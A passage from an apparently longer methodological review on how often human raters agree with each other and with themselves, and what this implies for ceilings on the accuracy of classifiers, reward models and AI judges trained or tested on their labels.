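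*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) tests the same point by simulation. Each simulated essay has a true score, and each simulated rater reports that score plus random error, rounded to the marking scale. The paper compares the raters' weighted kappa with that of an ideal program that always outputs the true score, using 100 runs at each of five noise levels. Agreement between raters never exceeded the theoretical ceiling, which closely matched the ideal program's kappa. The gap between the raters' agreement and the ceiling tended to grow with the noise. The paper concludes that agreement between people is "not a logical ceiling" but a conservative reference point. This seems right, although the simulation assumes that a true score exists and that raters' errors are random.

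For some tasks, the real target is a correct answer that nobody has recorded. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) try to compare people and models on this target using only human labels. They show that the average accuracy of a group of raters is at most the square root of their average agreement, provided that one rater being right does not make another less likely to be right. If raters agree 71.4 per cent of the time, the limit is 84.5 per cent. However, the exact formula counts each rater as agreeing perfectly with themselves, which raises the limit to 90 per cent for three raters. They acknowledge this and offer a version without the self-comparisons, which converges to the same value as the number of raters grows.

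Certifying a model as superhuman requires a lower limit on its accuracy. Its agreement with the raters' combined label can serve as that limit if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the error. This assumption may hold for simple classification, but it is doubtful for a reward model trained on raters who share a bias, such as a preference for fluent wrong answers, because the model learns the bias too. High agreement would then show only that the model predicts people's verdicts well, and the correct answers would have to come from another source.

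### Models that match people better than people match each other

Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the idea that agreement caps accuracy in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017). They found six papers that stated it explicitly, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source. A professional literature search service found no source either, but it did find six papers, most of them biomedical, with a total of 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. For these systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median performance was 0.836.

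Some of these comparisons use different measures for people and systems. Researchers in this field usually measure agreement between annotators with kappa and systems with F1, a score that combines how many of the relevant items a system finds with how many of its finds are correct. The two scores are practically the same when chance agreement is practically zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text. But they differ when there are two balanced options, because flipping a coin gives a kappa of 0 and an F1 of about 0.5. In one paper on detecting lies in trial testimony, the annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20, so a poor system could still have an F1 above that.

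Boguslav and Cohen also argue that their counterexamples are not flukes, because agreement and performance are strongly correlated (0.81) among the 20 systems. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting only systems that score above the agreement rate makes the two numbers rise together even if they are unrelated. The correlation fell to 0.51 when Boguslav and Cohen included the systems that scored below the agreement rate. The survey shows that the supposed rule had no stated basis, but not how often models exceed the agreement rate.

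Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) avoided the mismatch in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* by using the same measures for people and models. They simulated two annotators who sort items into two classes. Each item has a single feature x, drawn from a normal distribution, and each annotator gives the positive label with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Each annotator labels half of a 1,000-item training set, and both label the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model then learns from the training labels.

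Over 100 repetitions, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, compared with 0.58 for one annotator against the other. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 between the annotators. The formulas for A and C predict a similar pattern for this pool, with an agreement rate of about 59 per cent and a ceiling of about 68 per cent, which is within the permitted range of 59 to 71 per cent. Because the simulated annotators follow the same rule, the result would also hold for one person labelling every test item twice.

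In a second, more realistic set of simulations, the annotators could have different thresholds for the positive label, be more consistent than before, or use a second feature hidden from the model. The model either always gave the more likely label or picked a label at random in proportion to the probabilities. Its accuracy exceeded the annotators' agreement rate in 46 of 54 combinations, including one in which the annotators had a respectable kappa of 0.61.

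Seven of the eight failures involved the model that answered at random. The eighth occurred when the annotators shared a threshold, were highly consistent and relied heavily on the hidden feature. People who consistently notice something the model isn't given will agree with each other more than with the model. Different thresholds widened the model's lead, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. Richie and colleagues suspect that the belief in a cap survived because most older models were missing so much that they fell short of human agreement anyway.

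AI judges, which are language models that rate the output of other models, now sometimes reach this point. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people independently labelled 168 images that an AI judge had already scored. Weighted kappa averaged 0.531 across pairs of people. It was 0.532, 0.547, 0.565 and 0.581 between the judge and each of the four people, so the judge agreed with each person at least as well as the people agreed with each other on average, though the margin is small. The judge's kappa against the majority of the four was 0.729, higher than for any pair of people.

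The rise from about 0.55 to 0.729 comes from changing the target, since the judge's scores are the same in both calculations. A fairer comparison would also measure people against an average, which is easier to match. Each person's labels correlated at between 0.587 and 0.657 with the average of the other three people's, while the judge's scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four. This still slightly favours the judge, because an average of four is steadier than an average of three. The sample also contained equal numbers of images at each of the judge's score levels, so the correlations might differ on an ordinary mix of images.

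*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) reports a similar result for 80 pairings of a job brief with a candidate's profile. The model scored within one point of annotator B on 96.2 per cent of them, while A and B, the two people who agreed most, were that close on 93.7 per cent. The difference is about two items, and B is the annotator the model matched best. With annotator A, the model's figure was 87.3 per cent. Averaged over all pairs of scorers, the model and a person were within one point on 87 per cent of items, and two people were on 86 per cent. The study is better evidence that models can match human agreement than that they can beat it.

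### Ceilings estimated from a few raters

Researchers can't observe p directly. An obvious substitute is the share of votes that went to the winner, but with few raters this is systematically too high. Suppose that five raters flip coins. They will split 5–0 on 2 pairs in 32, 4–1 on 10 and 3–2 on 20. The average share of the largest group is therefore

(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) / 32 = 0.6875.

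If five raters each decide by flipping a coin, on average 69 per cent of them will share the majority answer. That figure overstates the ceiling on a model's accuracy, because no model can be expected to predict a fair coin more than 50 per cent of the time. The average is 75 per cent with three raters and still 54 per cent with a hundred. Chance pushes the estimate up because whichever answer happens to get more votes is treated as the one raters favour.

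The agreement rate does not have this problem, as long as it compares two different people. Five coin-flippers who split 3–2 agree in 4 of their 10 possible pairings, and those who split 4–1 agree in 6. The average over all splits, weighted by their probability, is exactly 50 per cent. Two verdicts per pair are enough for an unbiased estimate of A, which then gives the range for C.

#### The TASTE design dataset

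The winner's share led to a misleading ceiling in a dataset of professional designers' preferences. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten designers in two groups of five. The designers compared posters, logos and other graphic designs made by four image generators on nine criteria, including typography and color harmony. Each group judged every pair of images for its prompts, with 80 prompts per criterion. The five designers in a group were unanimous on 17.3 per cent of the pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1 per cent and 3–2 on 46.6 per cent.

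Zhu and colleagues propose two ceilings for a model that predicts the panel's majority. The first, 0.741, is the winner's share of the votes. They describe it as the accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four, but the winner's share includes that designer's own vote. The second, 0.767, assumes that a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. If all five designers voted by coin flip, both formulas would give 0.6875. The paper lists 0.625 as the chance value of the winner's share, but the distribution of splits in its own appendix, which matches the one above, gives 0.6875. The designers' 0.741 is therefore only about 5 percentage points above what random votes would produce.

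A designer's rate of agreement with the majority falls from 74 per cent to about 60 per cent when the designer's own vote is left out and ties count as half. In a 3–2 split, the other four are tied 2–2 if the designer was on the winning side, and split 3–1 against the designer if not.

The vote splits also put limits on the ceiling C, if the five designers count as a random sample from a larger pool. Their agreement rate of 57.6 per cent limits C to at most 69.5 per cent, and having five votes per pair narrows the range further. Writing s for p(1 − p), the probability of a 3–2 split is 10s² and that of a 4–1 split is 5s − 15s², so the published shares determine the averages of both s and s². The ceiling for predicting one designer's verdict is lowest, at 63 per cent, if the pool is evenly divided on 53 per cent of pairs and splits about 79:21 on the rest. It is highest, at 69 per cent, if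 the pool is unanimous on 4 per cent of pairs and splits about 67:33 on the rest. Both mixtures would produce exactly the published shares.

For the majority of five, the same mixtures give ceilings of 70 and 81 per cent. The published 0.741 and 0.767 fall within this range, so they may be close to the true ceiling for the panel's majority, but the formulas behind them do not establish that. They are certainly too high for the accuracy one more designer would achieve, which is 61 or 62 per cent by the same calculation.

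Nine existing systems matched the panel's majority between 49.9 and 54.3 per cent of the time. A small model trained on the TASTE data reached 61.1 per cent, which Zhu and colleagues conclude is still about 13 points short of a single designer. But if the test pairs have the same mix of panel splits as the whole dataset, the model roughly matches a designer. It could still improve, since a perfect predictor would reach at least 70 per cent.

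The trained model got only 65.3 per cent of the pairs on which the designers voted 5–0 right, and the paper compares this with a ceiling of 100 per cent. But some panels of five are unanimous by luck. In both mixtures, a sixth designer would agree with a unanimous panel only about 73 per cent of the time.

#### An assumption of equal noise

A ceiling can also be wrong because it assumes too much about how disagreement is spread across items. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked 203 travel experts to compare itineraries, with three experts judging each of 1,468 pairs. The experts agreed 71.7 per cent of the time. From this, the paper derives a "human reliability ceiling" of 83.9 per cent, the highest value that this rate allows with three possible verdicts. That figure is correct only if every pair is equally hard to judge. If the experts were unanimous on some pairs and guessed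 at random on the others, the ceiling for predicting a single verdict could be as low as 71.7 per cent.

The two figures also have different targets, since the paper's scoring formula matched 60.3 per cent of the experts' majority labels, while the 83.9 per cent figure is for a single expert. If noise were equal across pairs, a perfect predictor would match the majority label of three experts more than 95 per cent of the time. How far the formula falls short of the maximum possible accuracy therefore depends on both the assumption about noise and the choice of target, so the paper's estimate that the formula achieves 82 per cent of human reliability should not be taken too literally.

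#### Emotion labels

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines how much the choice of method matters. Its main data come from GoEmotions, a collection of short texts labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral" by an average of 3.4 people per text. Inoshita merged the labels into seven classes and, separately, into four. For each text, the smallest possible error in predicting a random annotator's label is 1 minus the share of people who would choose the most popular label. The irreducible error is the average of this value over all the texts.

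Estimates of that share differ widely. Calculated directly from the observed vote shares, the irreducible error for seven classes is 25.8 per cent. A method that corrects for the small number of annotators gives 39.1 per cent. The main classifier in the study, a publicly available model trained on GoEmotions, had an error of 38.8 per cent, so it is either 13 points short of the best possible accuracy or already there, depending on the method.

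Inoshita expresses this as the irreducible error divided by the classifier's error. A value of 1 means that the classifier can't improve, and a value of 0.4 means that 60 per cent of its errors are avoidable in principle. For the same classifier, the ratio ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 across methods. No classifier can make fewer errors than the irreducible minimum, so Inoshita treats values above 1 as a warning that the ceiling estimate is wrong or that test labels have leaked into training. The ratio also differed between classifiers under a single method, from 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model given eight examples, to 1.01 for the most accurate trained classifier.

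Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about 33 per cent of the main classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. This figure comes from the methods that give the lowest values, one of which first removes an estimated share of annotation noise. Removing noise makes the figure especially cautious, because the classifier is tested on labels from real annotators, whose slips are just as hard to predict as their honest differences of opinion. The true irreducible share is probably higher, but these data can't show by how much. The figure applies only to a predictor that is given the text but no information about the annotator.

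Results were similar for offensive language and irony. Under the cautious method, 41 per cent of a classifier's error on offensiveness and 36 per cent on irony were irreducible, while less cautious methods gave values between 60 and 67 per cent. Having more annotators per text narrows the gap between methods. On a dataset of emotional texts with an average of 8.5 annotators each, the estimates of irreducible error differed by about 5 percentage points, compared with 10 for GoEmotions with four classes.

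## How often does a rater give the same verdict twice?

Ten people who had chosen between pairs of AI answers judged some of the same pairs again three days later, and chose the same answer 68 per cent of the time. This is one of very few measurements of self-agreement on preference pairs, and it comes from only 75 repeated choices. In most preference datasets, no rater judges the same pair twice. A systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that studies of other kinds of language labelling rarely report self-agreement either.

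Separating occasion noise from lasting differences between people requires repeat verdicts from the same rater, because these hold the rater's taste fixed. If raters in a pool agree with themselves nearly 100 per cent of the time, nearly all the disagreement between them is lasting, and a predictor could learn it from their past verdicts. If they agree with themselves no more often than with each other, knowing who is rating does not improve prediction.

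Asking a rater the same question twice measures consistency only if the rater has forgotten the first verdict, since a rater who remembers it can copy it. Researchers therefore hide earlier choices, leave repeats unmarked or wait a few days. AI models can avoid the problem by labelling the texts in separate new sessions, as they did for *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of how annotators' labels vary. With people, a long wait creates a different problem, because they may change permanently in the meantime. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels that each annotator gave to the same texts before and after the main round of work. The differences include the lasting effects of what the annotators learned in between, which are not occasion noise.

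### Seventy-five repeated choices

The 68 per cent comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use what they remember about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, but it had received personal information about the participant for only one of them. Participants could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same.

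The ten raters who returned after three days saw the same questions and answers again, but not their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent). The rate was 73.9 per cent (34 of 46) when they had found one answer much better the first time, and 58.6 per cent (17 of 29) when they had found it slightly better.

With 75 comparisons, the sampling error is plus or minus a little over 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 per cent. Even this range is too narrow if some participants were much more consistent than others, because each contributed seven or eight comparisons on average. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a sampling error of about 22 points. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but there are too few comparisons to confirm it.

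In all 75 comparisons, participants preferred one answer the first time but could answer "about the same" the second time, and the study also counts this milder change as disagreement. In the study's main data, 18 per cent of judgements were ties. If ties were equally common in the repeats, they would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 changes, and participants would have switched to the other answer only about ten times.

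If a person gives the same verdict twice 68 per cent of the time, the highest accuracy possible in predicting their verdicts is between 68 and 80 per cent. This follows from the bound derived for two raters, which applies equally to one person asked twice. The range is approximate because ties are possible. The limit applies even to a predictor that knows everything lasting about the person, as long as it doesn't know what was different about the day.

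For strong preferences, the same formula gives 74 to 85 per cent. The researchers used only strong preferences to train and test their reward model, because slight ones were so unstable. The model predicted 72.8 per cent of them correctly, which is about how often participants repeated their own strong preferences. It may therefore have less room to improve than you would expect from its 27 per cent error rate.

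Two features of this study could make self-agreement higher than in ordinary rating work. Unlike most paid raters, the participants judged answers to their own questions, so they might be expected to know what they wanted. The researchers also picked pairs of answers that differed substantially. Because participants saw answers based on their own questions and memories, the study has no agreement rate between people to compare with the 68 per cent.

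### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to search two existing datasets for prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. In PRISM, people scored the answers AI models gave them in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the score changes within annotators. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

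These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves, because similar prompts did not always get the same answer. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers as well as near-identical prompts. In the other 71, the person scored two different answers and may have liked one more.

Much the same is true of PluriHarms. Its 673 pairs of scores come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues consider one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, a request for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat should get a higher score. Annotators scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher in 106 cases, which is correct by the definitions in the paper's appendix. Excluding these cases would reduce the count of inconsistent pairs from 240 to 134, or 20 per cent of the total.

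The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a robustness check with a wider selection, 54.9 per cent of the 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity were inconsistent. The rate was 54.0 per cent with much less similar prompts included and 54.8 per cent with only identical ones. If people were reacting erratically to the same content, scores should differ less often as the prompts become more alike. The flat rate suggests that most of the differences came from something else, probably the answers.

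Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of similar pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine rather than limited to a few unreliable people. That figure fits the wider selection much better than it fits the 683 pairs, so the same doubt applies to it.

### Four explanations for a changed score

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted these cases into four types.

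| Type | What happened, on this interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but had to give a score | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
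| Genuine preference | The person had a real view that was not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and redesigning the task where it causes confusion. They would use genuine preferences for training, including those that conflict with other people's. For constructed preferences, they recommend asking better questions and interpreting the answers cautiously. In the Kanye West example, the person may have considered the reply balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Both views are reasonable, so averaging the scores would not necessarily bring a developer closer to a true score.

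We can't tell from the 44 cases how often people change their scores, because the researchers selected only cases in which the score had changed. To calculate a self-agreement rate, we would also need the number of identical answers that received similar scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't show how common each type is among consistent responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that the classification rests on their own judgement. For each case, they used the kind of content, the quality of the answer and the pattern of scores to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They treat this as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they assigned the categories partly by the kind of content, so the pattern follows partly from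 their method. A score of 10 for a polite greeting could also come from someone who considers greetings a waste of time, or who was unsure what the scale was for.

The context may also have changed between the two scores, since a person may judge a reply by what came earlier in the conversation or by the other answers on the screen. Some cases may involve only one occasion. In one, the user thanks the model for helpful advice and the model replies that it was happy to provide tips on investing. An exchange this specific is unlikely to happen twice in the same words, so the scores of 100 and 50 may belong to duplicate replies within a single conversation.

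### Different wording, different score

No annotator in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, but the dataset has seven pairs of similar prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of those pairs made the same request in different words. Annotators scored the two versions within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of 281 cases, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. One annotator gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

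The effect varied with the subject. Only 5 per cent of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart on two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22 per cent on reverse-engineering software and 24 per cent on the reactor. Scores can differ less on harmless questions because nearly everyone scores them close to zero.

Some of this variation is predictable. The reactor prompts had average scores of 80 and 65, so annotators as a group found one version more harmful. They may have reacted to superficial wording or seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", but a model could learn the shared reaction in either case. The software prompts had almost identical averages, 48 and 49, although more than a fifth of annotators scored the two versions very differently. These differences went in both directions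 and would be much harder to predict from the text.

The test is limited because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and there were only three such pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded prompts. Two people gave scores at least 15 points apart, but the survey is too small to add much.

### Inconsistent raters found less harm

In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Averaging many ratings would largely cancel out random changes in scores, but not a systematic difference like this one. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

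A developer who removes inconsistent raters to reduce noise might end up with a stricter model. Screening applicants would not help much either, because demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency between raters.

But the correlation doesn't show that inconsistency makes people lenient. Part of the relationship may come from the limits of the scale, because an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has less room to vary than one who uses the middle. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6 per cent. Consistent raters aren't necessarily right either, since someone who gives every prompt the maximum score is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

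### Is it just inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation for all these findings, which is that people weren't paying attention. They report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. They add that inconsistency varies with the wording and the type of content, which they would not expect from random carelessness.

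The reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. People who pass an attention check may still skim later items. Carelessness could also vary with content, because raters have little reason to read a greeting as closely as an argument about politics. The researchers themselves count some people's apparent failure to read an answer as a measurement artifact.

Another objection is that developers could handle inconsistency with better statistical models, for example by estimating how noisy each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are useful. If a rater chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts, they think developers can defensibly train on this as a weak preference. But they worry that the same 75 per cent could come from a rater whose choice depends on the order of the answers or on the wording, and a reward model shouldn't learn those effects.

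That concern is about what developers should train on. Effects of order or wording are useful for predicting verdicts, because a predictor that can see the rater's screen can take them into account. When a rater has a true non-attitude, the predictor can give only the odds of each verdict, unless something else about the occasion reveals the choice.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they don't claim that most ratings are meaningless. They also accept that it is still unknown how common the problem is and how much it affects finished models. They answer critics who consider repeated ratings too expensive by saying that even a small set of repeated items would be informative.

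### Repeats in other labelling tasks

Some recent projects already include a set of repeated items. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) asked ten people what they would want a household or service robot to do in 1,800 scenes, and showed each person 20 of the scenes twice without marking them as repeats. The repeats added only about 1 per cent to the work. The benchmark weights each participant by self-agreement, so an AI model's score depends more on how well it predicts the most consistent people.

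Measuring self-agreement in a dataset of preference pairs would also take relatively few repeated verdicts. If self-agreement is near 68 per cent, about 930 repeats would reduce the sampling error to 3 points, or to somewhat more if people differ in consistency. Those repeats would equal just over 2 per cent of the roughly 42,000 verdicts in MultiPref.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) examines whether people stand by their labels on review. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 items and explained each label, then later reviewed their own labels and explanations. Krippendorff's alpha between the annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when only the labels that passed this review counted, which suggests that some of the original disagreement came from labels that the annotators who gave them no longer accepted. Alpha rose to 0.69 after the annotators had also reviewed each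 other's work.

The study drew its items from examples on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the starting value was bound to be fairly low. The study's own annotators could also see their previous labels and reasons, so their reviews measure whether they could still defend an answer, which is easier than reaching it again. The gain from peer review is harder to interpret because peer review removes unusual but sincere labels along with mistakes.

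### When scores and comparisons conflict

Changing the form of the question can also change the verdict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human judgements of 500 pairs of AI answers. Some people scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, while others compared the two answers directly. The preferences implied by the scores conflicted with the direct comparisons on 59.4 per cent of the pairs.

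Most of the disagreement in this often-cited result involved ties. In 45 per cent of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one about 66 per cent of the time. Still, the overall match of 40.6 per cent is not much above the 33 per cent expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated.

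The result also doesn't show that people contradict themselves, because thirteen workers did the scoring and a different thirteen made the comparisons. The analysis also combined three people's judgements for each label. Some of the conflict must therefore come from differences between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev gave the same students both tasks, and the pairs on which the students disagreed with each other still tended to differ between scoring and comparing.

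Bansal and colleagues also gave both tasks to a single AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, with the randomness in its output set to zero. Its scores and comparisons conflicted on 58 per cent of 42,000 pairs, again mostly because of ties. Differences between judges can't explain this conflict, and chance can explain little of it, so much of it must come from the format.

Raters' explanations indicate how this can happen. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull. People who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Comparing answers directly may draw attention to their differences, while scoring them separately encourages people to check each answer against the request.

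The rating format can also affect how a finished system is assessed. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 answers to a question. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained model, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. A developer who changes the format between training and evaluation may therefore mistake a stable effect of the format for inconsistency in the raters.

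## How much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people?

Nobody appears to have measured this for preference pairs. The calculation is simple, but it requires knowing both how often two people agree and how often one person gives the same verdict when asked again, for the same raters and the same pairs. A few preference studies report one of these rates, but none seems to report both. Researchers have had to infer the answer from other evidence and have reached opposing conclusions.

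### Harsh raters, personal reactions and bad days

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) divides unwanted variation in professional judgement into three kinds. *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book in strategy+business, gives an example of each. The first two kinds are lasting differences between people. Level noise is a difference between people's averages, as when some judges sentence bank robbers more harshly than others do. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to a particular case, as when two underwriters price the same insurance policy differently. The third kind, occasion noise, is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

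The term "noise" is less helpful for prediction than for court sentencing, where the outcome should not depend on which judge hears the case. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the employee's performance and that the rest is noise. That noise includes both a manager's lasting generosity and the effect of a passing good mood, and only the generosity can be learned from past ratings.

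Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variation in scores more finely. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and AI raters who scored the writing of 30 people. A score can depend on the writer, the task, the rater, any two of these in combination, and all three together. The three-way term also includes any variation the other terms don't explain, so if a rater scores each text only once, the method can't distinguish a personal reaction to that text from a lapse of attention.

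Level noise is hard to interpret even when researchers can isolate it. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that a person who rates every voice as highly attractive may enjoy voices more than others do, or may just use the upper part of the scale. The study therefore counts only people's reactions to particular voices as personal taste.

Comparisons largely avoid this problem because a harsh rater marks down both answers, so the harshness cancels out. The level noise that remains comes from habits that apply to every pair, such as favouring the answer on the left. Most lasting differences in preference data should therefore be pattern noise, such as one rater liking short answers and another liking long ones.

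### The formula for two possible verdicts

For a given preference pair, let p be the probability that a particular rater chooses the first answer on a random occasion. This probability differs from rater to rater, with mean m and variance v over the pool.

Two different raters disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). One rater who judges the pair twice gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). The average of p² over the pool is m² + v, so the average of 2p(1 − p) is 2m(1 − m) − 2v. If A is the agreement rate and S is self-agreement, then

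1 − A = 2m(1 − m)

1 − S = 2m(1 − m) − 2v.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives S − A = 2v. Dividing this by the total disagreement, 1 − A, gives

lasting share = (S − A) / (1 − A) = v / (m(1 − m)).

The expression on the right is the variance between raters divided by the total variance of the verdicts. For a whole dataset, A and S are averages over the pairs.

Suppose that half the pool chooses the first answer with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.35. The average is 0.65, so two raters agree with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. A rater from the first half repeats a verdict with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and one from the second half with probability 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. Self-agreement is the average of these, 0.725. The lasting share is

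(0.725 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.18 / 0.455, or about 40 per cent.

In 1,000 comparisons between two different raters, 455 would produce disagreements, while asking 1,000 raters twice would produce 275 changed verdicts. The difference of 180, about 40 per cent of the disagreements, arises because the two halves of the pool have different preferences. The other 60 per cent come from raters who don't always give the same verdict, most of them in the second half.

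The formula also works for ratings on a scale, with correlations in place of agreement rates. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated the same faces twice. The same person's two ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked correlated at 0.87, while different people's ratings correlated at 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. The study concludes that people mostly share a standard for gender, whereas private taste plays a much larger part for dominance.

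That is right as a description of people's stable judgements, about 91 per cent of whose variance is shared for gender and 60 per cent for dominance. But the lasting share of the disagreement is almost the same for both traits, at 38 per cent for gender and 40 per cent for dominance. Ratings of dominance contain more private taste, but also more variation from one occasion to the next. A high agreement rate between people therefore doesn't mean that the few remaining disagreements are accidents. (Correlations ignore differences in harshness, so these shares leave out level noise.)

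### Why the share is unknown for preference pairs

Combining rates from different studies doesn't give a reliable estimate of the lasting share of disagreement. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their verdicts 68 per cent of the time, but no two people in that study judged the same pair. Combining that 68 per cent with the agreement rates of 56 to 71 per cent from other recent studies gives a lasting share anywhere from 27 per cent to minus 10 per cent. A negative share is impossible within one pool, because v can't be less than zero. The negative figure arises because the studies used different people, pairs and response options.

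*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes closer. Its annotators rated how similar two AI answers were, and later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. For different annotators, however, the paper reports how often two scores fell within one point of each other (78 to 84 per cent), which cannot go into the same formula as exact matches. The annotators also judged similarity rather than which answer was better, and with 24 repeats the sampling error is close to 20 percentage points.

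The share of disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people is practical to measure. Organizers of machine-translation contests have reported how often people who rank translations agree with each other and with themselves. If raters agree with each other about 62 per cent of the time, 930 repeated judgments would be enough to estimate self-agreement to within 3 percentage points and that share to within about 8.

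The design of the repeats would affect the result. Raters who copy a verdict they remember make the disagreement look more lasting than it is. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that memory had little effect on repeated ratings of beauty, even though the images were easy to remember. A rater may find it easier, though, to recall an argument for one of two chatbot answers. Reversing the order of the answers makes the disagreement look less lasting, because a rater who always favours the left-hand answer will contradict the earlier verdict, and that lasting habit will count as occasion noise.

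### Lasting habits in a related task

The *VariErr NLI* dataset offers some indirect evidence. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, then two months later reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used these data to separate several sources of variation. Its framework includes the difficulty of the item, an annotator's general tendencies, an annotator's lasting interpretation of a particular item, and variation within one person.

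The model they fitted to departures from the consensus label has fewer components. Its estimated variance is 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between rounds. A model of this kind also has a fixed chance component of 3.29 on the same scale, so annotators' general tendencies make up only about 2 per cent of the total. Lasting differences may be larger than this share suggests, because the model has no term for an annotator's lasting interpretation of a particular item. The chance component therefore includes both pattern noise and occasion noise.

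On items that Chew and colleagues classed as ambiguous, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher than on other items, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. If people disagreed about ambiguous items because they were wavering, they should have rejected more of their labels. Many of them seem to have stood by different readings.

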